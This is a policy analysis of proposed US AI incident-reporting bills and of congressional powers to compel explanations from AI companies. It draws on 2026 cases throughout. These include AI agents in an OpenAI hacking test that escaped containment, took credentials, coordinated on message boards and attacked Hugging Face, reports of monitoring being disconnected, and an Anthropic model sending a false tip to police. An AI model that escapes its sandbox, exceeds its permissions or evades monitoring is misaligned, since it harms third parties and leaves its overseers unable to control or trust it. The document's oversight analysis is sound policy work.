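| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Incident reports; a public report on each newly deployed model |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published risk framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

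Incident reporting is required at the lowest tier, so the duty does not depend on a company's revenue or spending. A start-up with no customers would have to report incidents once it had trained a model above the computing threshold. This scope is broader than the sponsors' description. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and the most advanced models.

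The government might not know that such a start-up existed, though. Only large developers have to register, and a company counts as large only if it meets both the spending test and the revenue test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the spending test because it should bring secretive, well-funded laboratories with modest revenue into the public register, but it would do so only for those with more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing would stay off the register but would still have to report incidents.

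A computing threshold lets a developer work out for itself whether it is covered, without waiting for a ruling. But it measures computation rather than danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. The bill requires the Commerce Department to consider these efficiency gains when it reviews the thresholds every two years. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the thresholds, but the bill allows the department only to raise them.

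Both bills also limit reporting to certain models. The FRONTIER Act requires a report on an incident involving "a frontier model of such developer", and Moran's bill requires one on activity related to a designated model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. If Anthropic trained it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act would not require a report on anything it did, even though Anthropic would be covered for its larger models. A small model with web access and poor supervision can do real harm, so it would make more sense to cover every agent that a covered developer builds.

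### Tests and products run by someone else

Both bills require the developer to report an incident, but only once it knows enough about what happened. Neither requires a report from an outside evaluator that runs a test or a customer that runs a product. In AISI's July test, AISI ran the agents and received the alert, while Anthropic and OpenAI had made the models. If either bill had been law and the events had been reportable, each company would have had to report separately on its own model. Its reporting period would have started when it learned what had happened, most likely from AISI. AISI would not have had to report, although only it was in a position to see all 19 unsanctioned actions together. An American reporting law would also be awkward to apply to AISI because it is a British government body.

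The FRONTIER Act imposes reporting duties on one kind of evaluator, the independent verification organisation. This is a private assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, that very large developers must hire to judge whether their risk controls are adequate. If the assessor decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the department and the developer. If it concludes that a model's failings pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

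These duties concern the company's risk controls as a whole. An assessor that saw an agent break into a stranger's server would have nothing to file unless it judged that the break-in undermined its last assessment. METR, which OpenAI invited in for a single investigation, would have no duty unless it held a licence and OpenAI had retained it as an assessor.

Customers raise a larger problem than evaluators because they run far more agents. Suppose a bank buys access to a model and builds an agent that drafts payments for staff to approve, and the agent starts sending the payments without approval. The bank has the records, but the developer may not, particularly if its contract forbids it to keep the bank's data. Under both bills, the developer's reporting deadline would not start to run, and the bank would have no duty to report.

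Moran's bill does cover companies that substantially modify a model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further, which changes its weights). This applies only if the Secretary determines that the change brings the model over a threshold. The bank in this example has only added tools and instructions, so the bill doesn't cover it. The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply to modified models. It adds the computing used for the original training to that used for later changes, which suggests that a company could become a frontier developer by lightly retraining someone else's large model. But the company must also have "trained" a frontier model, and it is unclear from the bill whether light retraining counts.

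The FRONTIER Act would at least let the bank report an incident, because it requires a confidential reporting channel open to the public as well as developers. The department must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. Moran's bill has no public channel. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers organisations that test agents as well as those that train them, so it would apply to AISI's American counterparts, but only as advice.

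Congress could deal with much of this without regulating every company that uses an agent. It could make developers include a term in their contracts requiring evaluators and business customers to tell them promptly when an agent oversteps. The developer's reporting deadline would run from that notice. But every report would still pass through the company with the most to lose from it, so evaluators, who have the expertise to recognize an incident and no product to protect, should also be able to report directly to the agency.

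### What a developer has to know

Under Moran's bill, the seven days start when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, so someone at the company must actually have formed that belief. If staff saw the warning signs but honestly misread them, the company can argue that the seven days never started.

The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The developer need not hold that belief itself, as long as a sensible person with the same facts would. A company could not avoid the deadline by misjudging an alert, as OpenAI did in June, but it could by never reading its logs, because it would not have learned the facts.

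Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act uses a third standard, "should have known", which lawyers call constructive knowledge. It covers a company that lacks the facts because it failed to look for them. A regulator applying it would ask what reasonable monitoring would have shown, and when. Trahan published a summary of the revised bill on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

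None of these phrases specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. At OpenAI, one team knew of the message board from around 26 May, while the leaders of the July response did not know of it or did not grasp its significance. Courts usually treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, but they are less consistent about combining pieces of information held by different employees. If the May team's knowledge counted, a 72-hour deadline would have expired around 29 May and a seven-day deadline around 2 June.

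The Commerce Department could resolve this by naming the roles whose knowledge counts, such as the staff who respond to security alerts and the person in charge of a test. Moran's bill gives it broad enough powers to do so, but the FRONTIER Act may not. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority under that bill as narrow, and the listed subjects include the format and procedure of reports but not the meaning of knowledge.

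### Filing dates in the Hugging Face case

The table shows when a report would have been due, counting from four starting points. It assumes that the bills were in force, that they covered the models and that the events were reportable.

| Starting point | What had happened | 24 hours | 72 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | First alert; responders see the message board | 28 June | 30 June | 4 July |
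| 5 July | Second alert; responders find signs of a full compromise of the package service | 6 July | 8 July | 12 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent system | 17 July | 19 July | 23 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own test | 21 July | 23 July | 27 July |

The FRONTIER Act's deadline in the 24-hour column applies only to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and nothing published about the Hugging Face attack suggests such a risk. Those reports go to a law enforcement agency instead of the Commerce Department. The 72-hour duty to report to Commerce applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, so a company could read the bill as requiring it to report the most dangerous incidents only to law enforcement. The sponsors probably want both reports, and adding a few words to the bill would make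 that clear.

Under Moran's bill, the Secretary must also require "expedited reporting" of activity that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The harm need not be physical injury, and the bill doesn't specify the number of hours. The Secretary may also set a period shorter than seven days for all initial reports. A strict Secretary could therefore make Moran's deadline the shorter of the two.

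Whether the reporting period would start on 27 June depends on the knowledge standard. Responders had seen the message board by then, and a reasonable person would probably have concluded from it that the agents were getting round a safeguard. Under Moran's wording, OpenAI could cite the on-call staff's advice to let the run continue as evidence that it did not believe anything serious had happened. That advice would help OpenAI much less under the FRONTIER Act's wording. A report due on 30 June would have reached the government 11 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

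By 5 July, responders could see that something had taken over the package service. That break-in would have met any of the three knowledge standards, although the attack on Hugging Face had not yet begun. A 72-hour report would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet, and a seven-day report on 12 July, when they were already inside Hugging Face's systems. *Congress moves at tech pace* contrasts the present 72 hours with the 15 days allowed in an earlier draft. The 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI notified JFrog on 6 July, which shows that it could describe the flaw within a day.

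The case for starting the reporting period on 16 July is weak, because Hugging Face's announcement did not identify the model. The period could start then only under a "should have known" standard. A regulator would have to argue that OpenAI should have checked whether its own hacking agents were the attackers, because it had caught them breaking out 11 days earlier. OpenAI could answer that it thought it had fixed the problem. Its monitoring did not flag the renewed activity until 19 July.

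OpenAI knew about the attack from 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day. A law whose reporting deadline ran only from 20 July would have produced a more detailed confidential report, but the government would not have learned about the attack any sooner.

An early report might not have prevented the attack, because on 8 July OpenAI believed that it had contained the agents and would presumably have said so. The report would have been more clearly useful on 16 July, when Hugging Face described an attack by an autonomous agent system. An official who already had a report about agents escaping from a hacking test could have called OpenAI that afternoon, four days before the companies made the connection themselves. But someone at the Commerce Department would have had to compare its confidential reports with public disclosures and with what Hugging Face had told law enforcement, and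 neither bill assigns that task to anyone.

Both bills allow for errors in early reports, which companies sometimes give as a reason to object to short deadlines. OpenAI's July explanation of its agents' aims, for example, contained errors. Moran's bill requires the Secretary to design the system so that companies can report before they have all the facts, and it requires supplements as new information emerges. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report. A short first notice followed by a fuller account puts little burden on a company that has already found the problem.

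### The Philadelphia tip and slow detection

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not limit how long an incident can go undetected, as the false homicide tip shows. According to Hoefer, the model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police department heard about it in early October. The police objected to the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. The tip may well fall outside the current definitions in both bills, but its dates are still a useful test of such a deadline.

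Published accounts do not give the exact day of detection. If it was 25 September, a 72-hour report would have been due on 28 September and a seven-day report on 2 October. Anthropic could have met either deadline and still have left the tip in the department's files for more than two months. The bills would have given it the same 72 hours or seven days if it had been paying attention and had found the tip the day after the model sent it.

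Deadlines that start when a developer discovers an incident can discourage developers from searching for incidents. A developer that searches its records thoroughly finds more incidents, starts more deadlines and has more chances to miss one than a developer that rarely searches. Only companies that have discovered an incident can be penalized for reporting it late. The same problem affects Anthropic's other disclosures, since one of the 20 visa applications dates from May and the company did not make them public until October.

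A "should have known" standard is the most direct answer. For the tip, a regulator might decide that any company letting a model use random live web pages should review what the model submitted within, say, a week. The reporting period would then have started in July, and Anthropic would have missed the deadline long before it found anything. The drawback is that a company learns its deadline only afterwards, from a regulator who already knows where the evidence was. Anthropic's search of its transcripts for signs of internet access shows that very large reviews are possible, but by then the company knew what it was looking for.

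Another approach is to make monitoring a separate duty. The law could require a developer that runs agents with live internet access to review their outside actions at set intervals. Skipping a review would be a breach, regardless of what the developer might have found. The company could plan for these dates. This approach would also have suited the Philadelphia case, because a form submission leaves a record that an automatic filter can detect.

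A report should at least show how long the company took to notice the incident. An official needs both the date of the incident and the date of discovery to calculate this, and neither bill lists both. Moran's bill requires the date the developer discovered the information, while the FRONTIER Act requires the date of the incident. The department could add the missing date by regulation under either bill, which is about the easiest improvement available.

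The police department's complaint also points to a gap that no deadline would close. Both bills require reports to government officials, but neither requires the developer to tell the person or organisation affected by an incident. If the tip had been reportable, Anthropic could have filed with the Commerce Department on time and still left the police to find out from the news. A call from OpenAI would have helped Hugging Face more than a federal filing, because Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker it could not name.

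### How reports would reach Congress

Under Moran's bill, the Secretary of Commerce would inform ten people. In the House they are the Speaker, the minority leader, and the chairs of the committees on Science, Energy and Commerce, and Intelligence. In the Senate they are the majority and minority leaders and the chairs of the committees on Commerce, Energy and Natural Resources, and Intelligence.

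The Secretary must inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any report submitted "under paragraph (2)", which in that part of the bill covers supplemental reports. Read literally, the bill does not send Congress an initial report that shows no imminent or ongoing risk. The leaders would hear about the matter only if the developer later filed a supplement.

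Suppose two developers each discover that an agent has bypassed a safeguard, and neither case is urgent. The first investigates within the seven days and files a complete report. The second files an incomplete report and adds to it a month later. Under this wording, Congress would learn only about the second case. The drafters may have meant the 30-day rule to cover every report on reportable activity, which the bill defines in a different paragraph (2). Replacing the cross-reference would fix the problem.

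The bill's 48-hour rule for notifying Congress is narrower than its publicity suggests. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, lists evidence that a model can improve itself among the serious matters that would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Under the bill's text, the 48-hour rule depends only on whether the risk is imminent or ongoing. A laboratory that found its new model could automate much of AI research would have to tell the Commerce Department, but the department could reasonably conclude that the danger was serious without being imminent, in which case Congress would not be told until a supplement arrived.

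In the Hugging Face case, when the ten recipients were notified would have depended largely on the Secretary's view of the risk. If OpenAI had filed on 12 July, while the attack was under way, and the department had recognised an ongoing risk, the recipients would have known by 14 July. If OpenAI had filed on 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended, the Secretary could have treated the danger as over. A supplement filed on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report, would have led to a notice by 25 September, more than six weeks after Casar and his colleagues began writing letters.

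The notice might contain very little. The Secretary must "inform" the ten recipients about each report, but the bill does not require the Secretary to give them the report or a summary of it.

The list leaves out some obvious recipients, including the House Homeland Security Committee, whose cybersecurity subcommittee was asking OpenAI for a briefing by the end of July, and the Armed Services, Judiciary and Oversight committees in both chambers. It also leaves out every committee's senior minority member. When one party controls both chambers, as the Democrats will from January, eight of the ten recipients come from the majority and the other two are the minority leaders. By comparison, when the president restricts notice of a covert action to a handful of leaders, federal law includes the senior minority members of both intelligence committees. Casar, who has done more than most members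 to question OpenAI about the attack, would see a report under Moran's bill only if a recipient shared it with him.

The Secretary may share reports with other executive branch agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, subject to the bill's limits on how they can be used. Because sharing is optional, a report on an incident that began as a hacking test could stay at the Commerce Department unless someone there decided to share it with CISA.

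Reports under the FRONTIER Act would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary. The department would have 180 days from enactment to set up the reporting channel, and access would be limited to staff who need to know. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. Congress and the president would instead receive a yearly report, starting no later than 1 January 2028, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office had reviewed. This report would leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets, a developer's security or national security.

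As a result, the attorney general of Texas or California could read about an incident soon after it happened, while the chair of the committee that wrote the law waited months for a summary without names. Yearly totals help show trends once there are many reports, but the July definition is so narrow that there may be only a few each year. The department would then have to choose between a summary vague enough to protect the companies and one detailed enough to be useful. If the summary covered a single attack as large as the one on Hugging Face, removing the names would hide little from anyone who follows the news.

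Moran's bill provides faster and more specific notice, and the FRONTIER Act ensures that every reviewed incident is at least counted in a total Congress can see. A single bill could combine these strengths without much difficulty. It could require that the chairs and senior minority members of the relevant committees be notified of each initial report within a fixed period, and that yearly totals be published.

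### The White House process and other proposals

While the bills waited in committee, the executive branch began making its own reporting arrangements. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that demanded immediate disclosure in October, also told developers to act quickly to repair any harm. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, is designing the reporting process. Hoefer says it will cover breaches, hacks and other incidents, and that the task force is also interested in jailbreaks.

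"Immediately" is hard to apply without a defined starting point, even though it sounds stricter than 72 hours. Anthropic told the police within days or at most a couple of weeks of finding the false tip. Whether that was immediate depends on what the company should have noticed in August. A demand from the White House also lacks the force of a statute. Officials can put pressure on a company that ignores them, particularly one that sells to the government, but a company that disagreed about what "immediately" required would not be breaking a reporting law. A later administration could drop the demand without a vote.

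Michael's post is at the Pentagon, which the Armed Services committees oversee, and neither committee is on Moran's list. If the Pentagon became the main recipient of incident reports while Congress was legislating for the Commerce Department, developers could end up reporting the same event to two departments whose congressional overseers do not routinely share what they learn.

The October guidance also sets up channels through which companies can voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST (part of the Commerce Department), the NSA (Pentagon) and CISA (Department of Homeland Security). Having several agencies is somewhat useful, since a company worried about stolen credentials needs different help from one worried about a model's training. But it also means that no single office can be assumed to have all the reports. This voluntary system is the only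 one of these arrangements that explicitly invites reports of near misses by agents whether or not a safeguard worked.

Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on 24 September that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford had proposed a different enforcer, the Federal Trade Commission, for disclosure requirements on certain AI companies. The commission is mainly a consumer protection and competition agency, and its long experience of pursuing companies for untrue public statements suits it to enforcing disclosure rules. It is less suited to receiving urgent warnings that agents are loose on someone else's network, so an incident duty enforced by the commission would still need a technical agency to take the first report.

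The most recent proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act), is also the least settled. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of it on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would include mandatory incident reporting, safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. It does not say who would receive the reports or how soon they would be due. Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text and working with the committees responsible, so they can still decide both, and what a developer must know before the deadline starts to run.

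## What Congress can compel a company to explain

Until a reporting law exists, members of Congress who want to know why an agent broke its limits have to get the explanation from the company. Congress has broad legal power to demand one, but that power belongs to committees and the majorities that run them. Most of the members who pressed OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were in the minority, so they could only write letters. OpenAI answered the main letter largely by pointing to public material, which left unanswered how often its agents had exceeded their limits before and which officials it had told.

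### From a letter to contempt

| Instrument | Who can use it | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| A member's letter | Any member | Bad publicity |
| A committee's request for a briefing, interview or documents | Usually the chair, sometimes with the senior minority member | Bad publicity, and the risk of a subpoena |
| An invitation to a hearing | The chair of the committee or subcommittee | The same |
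| A subpoena for documents or testimony | A committee or subcommittee by vote, or its chair where the rules allow | Possible contempt |
| Questions under oath | The committee holding the hearing or deposition | Possible contempt for a witness under subpoena; prosecution for lying |
| Contempt | The full House or Senate | Prosecution, a court order or, in theory, arrest |

The Congressional Research Service has noted that no court has directly recognised an individual member's right to use a committee's authority without permission from the committee or its chair. A letter from a chair therefore carries more weight than the same letter from any other member.

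The penalties for a false answer also depend on who is asking. The main federal statute on false statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001, carries up to five years in prison. In Congress's case, it mostly covers investigations and reviews under the authority of a committee, subcommittee or congressional office. A knowingly false reply to a subcommittee chairman's inquiry would probably fall under it, but the same reply to Casar, who wrote as a member, probably would not. The statute on obstructing congressional inquiries has a similar limit. Unlike perjury, a section 1001 violation does not require an oath, so an executive who lies in a private committee interview can go to prison.

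Casar, though, complained about what OpenAI left out and has not accused it of giving a false answer. An omission is rarely a crime when the company had no duty to answer. A subpoena or a reporting law would create that duty.

### Who can issue a subpoena

House Rule XI lets committees and subcommittees issue subpoenas by majority vote. It also lets a committee delegate that power to its chair, and most committees do. Senate Rule XXVI gives subpoena power to standing committees and their subcommittees, and each committee's rules determine whether the chair needs the senior minority member's agreement. The chair of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs no longer needs that agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). This change helps Rand Paul, who chairs the full committee, but not necessarily Josh Hawley, who chairs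 the subcommittee that has been investigating OpenAI.

The minority party can sometimes force a subpoena. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, moved in a House Oversight subcommittee to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, and three Republicans voted with the Democrats to pass the motion. Lee also signed Casar's August letter to OpenAI. Democrats could try the same with an AI company, but they would need a meeting at which a member can offer the motion and a few members of the majority willing to defy their chair.

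*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will not need it after 3 January 2027, when they gain subpoena power.

A reporting law would also give minority members a new way to get information about incidents at AI companies. A federal statute, 5 U.S.C. 2954, requires executive agencies to supply information when seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of the Senate Homeland Security committee, request it on a matter within the committee's jurisdiction. Rep. Greg Casar sits on House Oversight, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The statute doesn't cover companies, but he and six colleagues on the committee could use it to request a report that OpenAI had filed with the Commerce Department. Agencies have resisted such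 requests, and the courts have not settled whether members can sue to enforce them. A reporting law could also block these requests by restricting who may see the reports.

### Legislative purpose, jurisdiction and privilege

The Supreme Court confirmed Congress's power to investigate, which the Constitution doesn't mention, in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The case arose after the former attorney general's brother, a banker, refused a summons from a Senate select committee investigating the Justice Department. The Court held that Congress needs information to legislate and may compel private people to supply it, provided Congress could pass a law on the subject. An inquiry into AI agents easily meets this test, since members have already introduced bills on them.

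Congress may not use its investigative power to punish. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957) the Court said that Congress has no general power to expose people for the sake of exposure, and in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) it repeated that a subpoena may not serve law enforcement. In the August letter, however, Casar and his colleagues called for an investigation into the incident and "into OpenAI's culpability". A committee could subpoena the same records, but it would be wiser to say that it wants them in order to decide what a containment or reporting law should require. Courts rarely look for a hidden motive behind such a stated purpose.

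Under *Watkins*, a committee must also make clear what subject its questions concern before a witness can be convicted of contempt for refusing to answer them. John Watkins, a union organiser, had answered questions about himself but refused to name former Communists, and the Court overturned his conviction because the committee had not done so. The same rule protects an AI executive under subpoena. If a committee summoned one to discuss escaped agents and he declined to answer questions about layoffs, it could not expect a contempt charge to hold.

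A committee must also stay within the subjects its chamber has assigned to it. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Court sided with a man who had refused to tell a House committee who was buying his organisation's political books in bulk. The House had told the committee to study lobbying, which the Court read to mean direct approaches to Congress. Hawley's panel, the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, can fairly investigate attacks on public infrastructure. But if it subpoenaed the scoring rules of an internal test, OpenAI's lawyers would have some basis for arguing that the request fell outside the panel's assigned subjects.

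Individuals, unlike corporations, can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. Blumenthal (2026) told Altman that the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime", so an engineer might well decline to testify. A committee can, by a two-thirds vote, obtain an order granting the witness immunity, but testimony under immunity can cause a later prosecution to fail.

Attorney-client privilege is less certain. Committees have long maintained that they may decide whether to honour it, but the Court remarked in *Mazars* that people who are subpoenaed keep such privileges. OpenAI worked on its technical report with the security firm CrowdStrike, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). Companies often hire incident investigators through their lawyers so they can claim privilege over the working papers. If OpenAI did so, those papers would be among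 the first it fought to withhold.

A company has no right to withhold information from Congress because it is a trade secret. Committees can agree to receive trade secrets in confidence or in a closed session. Companies usually bargain for this, since the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. A member who read a company's secret into the record would face, at most, discipline by the chamber.

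*Mazars* is of limited use to companies. It set a demanding test for subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers because they involved a conflict between two branches of government, and OpenAI can't claim to be in that position. Under *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a company also cannot normally sue Congress to block a subpoena. It has to refuse to comply and wait to see whether the committee tries to enforce the subpoena.

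### What happens after a refusal

Enforcing a subpoena is slow because the committee must vote for contempt, and then the full chamber must too. Refusing a subpoena is a misdemeanour under 2 U.S.C. 192, punishable by one to twelve months in jail for a person and a fine that would be trivial for a large company. In practice, a US attorney, who works for the president, decides whether to prosecute. Trump has resisted regulation of AI, so if a Democratic House voted in 2027 to hold a company executive in contempt, the Justice Department could decline to act. Each chamber can in principle arrest someone itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

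The Senate has a better option against private companies. Under 28 U.S.C. 1365 it can ask the federal district court in Washington to order compliance, and anyone who defies the order can be held in contempt of court. The Senate used this power against Backpage, a classified advertising website. In October 2015 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Backpage's chief executive for records of how the site screened advertisements for sex trafficking. He refused, citing the First Amendment. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court and won in August. In January 2017 the subcommittee published findings, based on the company's internal records, that staff had deleted incriminating words from advertisements before running them.

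The Backpage case is encouraging because the records revealed things the company would never have volunteered. But 15 months passed between the subpoena and the report, and an AI developer would have replaced the models in question several times by then. The Senate also voted unanimously to sue, whereas a minority could filibuster such a resolution on a question that divided the parties. The House has no equivalent statute, although it has authorised its own lawsuits and judges have heard some of them.

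Most companies negotiate before a vote, so the threat of compulsion has more effect than the procedure itself. The threat is credible only if it comes from someone who can issue the subpoena.

### Casar's 23 questions and OpenAI's reply

Many of the 23 questions in the August letter had several parts. The table groups the questions by subject and compares what was public when OpenAI replied with what Casar listed as unanswered on 2 September. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards each rating requires.

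| Subject | Questions | Already public by 31 August | Unanswered, according to Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline and models | 1, 2, 23 | A dated account of the attack | What happened to the credentials and data the agents took |
| Monitoring and warnings | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | The June and July alerts and OpenAI's response | Reported cases in which someone disconnected monitoring during earlier tests |
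| Past breaches | 4, 13, 15, 17, 18 | The May breach and the message boards | How often models reached the internet without permission; how often internally deployed models overstepped in the past year, and how many of those events OpenAI disclosed; whether it has found every unauthorised action |
| Aims and incentives | 12 | Descriptions of the task and the scoring | The task prompt and scoring incentives themselves |
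| Notification | 16, 21 | OpenAI's contacts with Hugging Face and JFrog | Whether it told law enforcement or any government agency |
| Safeguards and future models | 3, 7, 11, 14, 19, 20, 22 | New security measures; the decision to turn filters off for the test | The models' rating under the Preparedness Framework; commitments on recurrence and on AI that improves itself |

According to Casar, OpenAI's reply referred him to its Black Hat talk, its technical report of 26 August, the assessments by METR and Redwood Research, and reports from Hugging Face and JFrog. He also found that the reply revealed "significant security errors". A footnote acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but, he wrote, did not describe or count them.

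OpenAI answered Casar most fully about the attack on Hugging Face, where a vague answer would have stood out because the victim and outside investigators had published their own accounts. It disclosed the least about matters that only it could know: how often agents had overstepped before, how it had rated the models, and whom it had informed.

Question 13 is the most useful of the 23. It asked how many times in the past year a model in internal use had left its sandbox, entered a system it had no access to, obtained credentials it had not been issued, evaded monitoring or changed its own permissions. It also asked how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government body, an affected company or the public. The question resembles category (A) of Moran's bill, and a full answer would give Congress nearly the same information as a year of incident reports. A company that keeps good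 records could answer with a table, and Congress would also want to know if OpenAI could not produce one.

Some of the other demands were weaker. No honest company could guarantee that an incident would never recur, or affirm that it had found every unauthorised action its models ever took. Question 4 is missing a verb. A committee lawyer drafting a subpoena would cut or rewrite these, leaving OpenAI fewer easy grounds for a partial reply.

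OpenAI's silence on whether it notified the FBI or CISA is harder to excuse. If it had notified either agency, it could have said so in a sentence, unless the agency had asked it not to.

### Anthropic's reply

Casar and 21 colleagues sent Anthropic a parallel letter on 10 August about the three break-ins it had disclosed in July, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. Anthropic replied on 24 August, a week before OpenAI did. In his follow-up, Casar (2026) called this reply insufficient too, saying it did not fully answer most of the letter's questions.

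His list overlaps heavily with the one he sent OpenAI. Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had overstepped in the past year, whom it had told, or what rules it had for escalating incidents to its leadership. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs but had not specified the period, the models or the kinds of test they covered. It had mentioned follow-up experiments but said very little about the results.

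The reply did disclose that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Casar inferred that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents. The dates don't quite support that inference, but they clearly suggest that OpenAI's announcement prompted the review.

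Casar had asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The company's later search found a fourth. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to this discovery, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already announced an in-depth analysis of its incidents two days before Casar's follow-up. The episode does show that a company asked for a complete count in August may not know the answer until September, which supports requiring supplements, as Moran's bill does.

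### Requests from other members

The earliest committee request was also the mildest. The letter of 31 July from Ogles and Ramirez, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), asked for a briefing but set no deadline and listed no numbered questions. Ogles and Ramirez also noted, as Casar's letters did not, that the filters that stop people misusing a model can stop defenders from using it to investigate an attack. Their letter had the most potential force of any that summer because a majority chairman and his Democratic counterpart signed it. However, a private briefing leaves the public with no record of what the company said.

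Blumenthal's letter of 9 September, sent a week after Casar's, shows how quickly questions go out of date. By then, according to Blumenthal, researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site for weeks to communicate with each other. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June and cut off access. Blumenthal asked when the company found out and why it had not disclosed the matter. His seven questions, with answers due on 24 September, also covered the limits OpenAI had placed on METR and Redwood, and when the safety committee of its board had heard about the breaches. As a single senator, he had no more power than Casar to compel answers.

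State authorities were quicker to protect the evidence. On 4 August a group of State attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all records that might bear on the attack, citing possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Casar's August letter asked for logs but did not ask OpenAI to preserve them. Attorneys general can generally follow such a request with legally binding demands.

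Hawley's inquiry came closest to a formal investigation. In early September, he sent Altman 16 questions on behalf of his subcommittee, with answers due by 1 October, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). He also asked for records of OpenAI's policies and of how it had handled rogue activity, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Hawley called the decision to keep testing reckless and accused the company of having "redacted many important details", in a letter quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*. Public Citizen and dozens of other groups had called for an immediate investigation almost six weeks earlier, in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).

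### The hearing of 30 September

On 10 August, Casar and 18 colleagues asked Speaker Johnson to arrange open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Committee chairs call their own hearings, and Casar had asked Johnson to work with them, so *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) overstates the Speaker's role with its headline "Only Mike Johnson can make it happen". But a Republican chair was unlikely to summon the industry's leaders against the Speaker's wishes. Johnson did see AI executives on 29 September, in a closed meeting with Trump.

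Hawley held his hearing the next day, with no witnesses who worked for an AI developer. The five who took the oath, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), were Chris Painter, the president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown; Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project.

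Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation arrived on the Friday, five days before the hearing. Senate rules normally require a week's public notice of a hearing, so Altman had a fair excuse for missing that date, though not for refusing a later one. The company added that it had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties. Private meetings suit a company because it chooses whom to see, nobody takes an oath, and members can later rely only on their memories of what was said.

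The timing was also odd because OpenAI's answers to Hawley's 16 questions were due on 1 October, the day after the hearing, so the senators could not use them to question anyone that morning. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Sen. Hawley's office, records that a year earlier, in an inquiry into chatbots and children, he heard from parents first and then demanded documents from the companies. But for a technical failure inside a company, documents are more useful before the witnesses appear.

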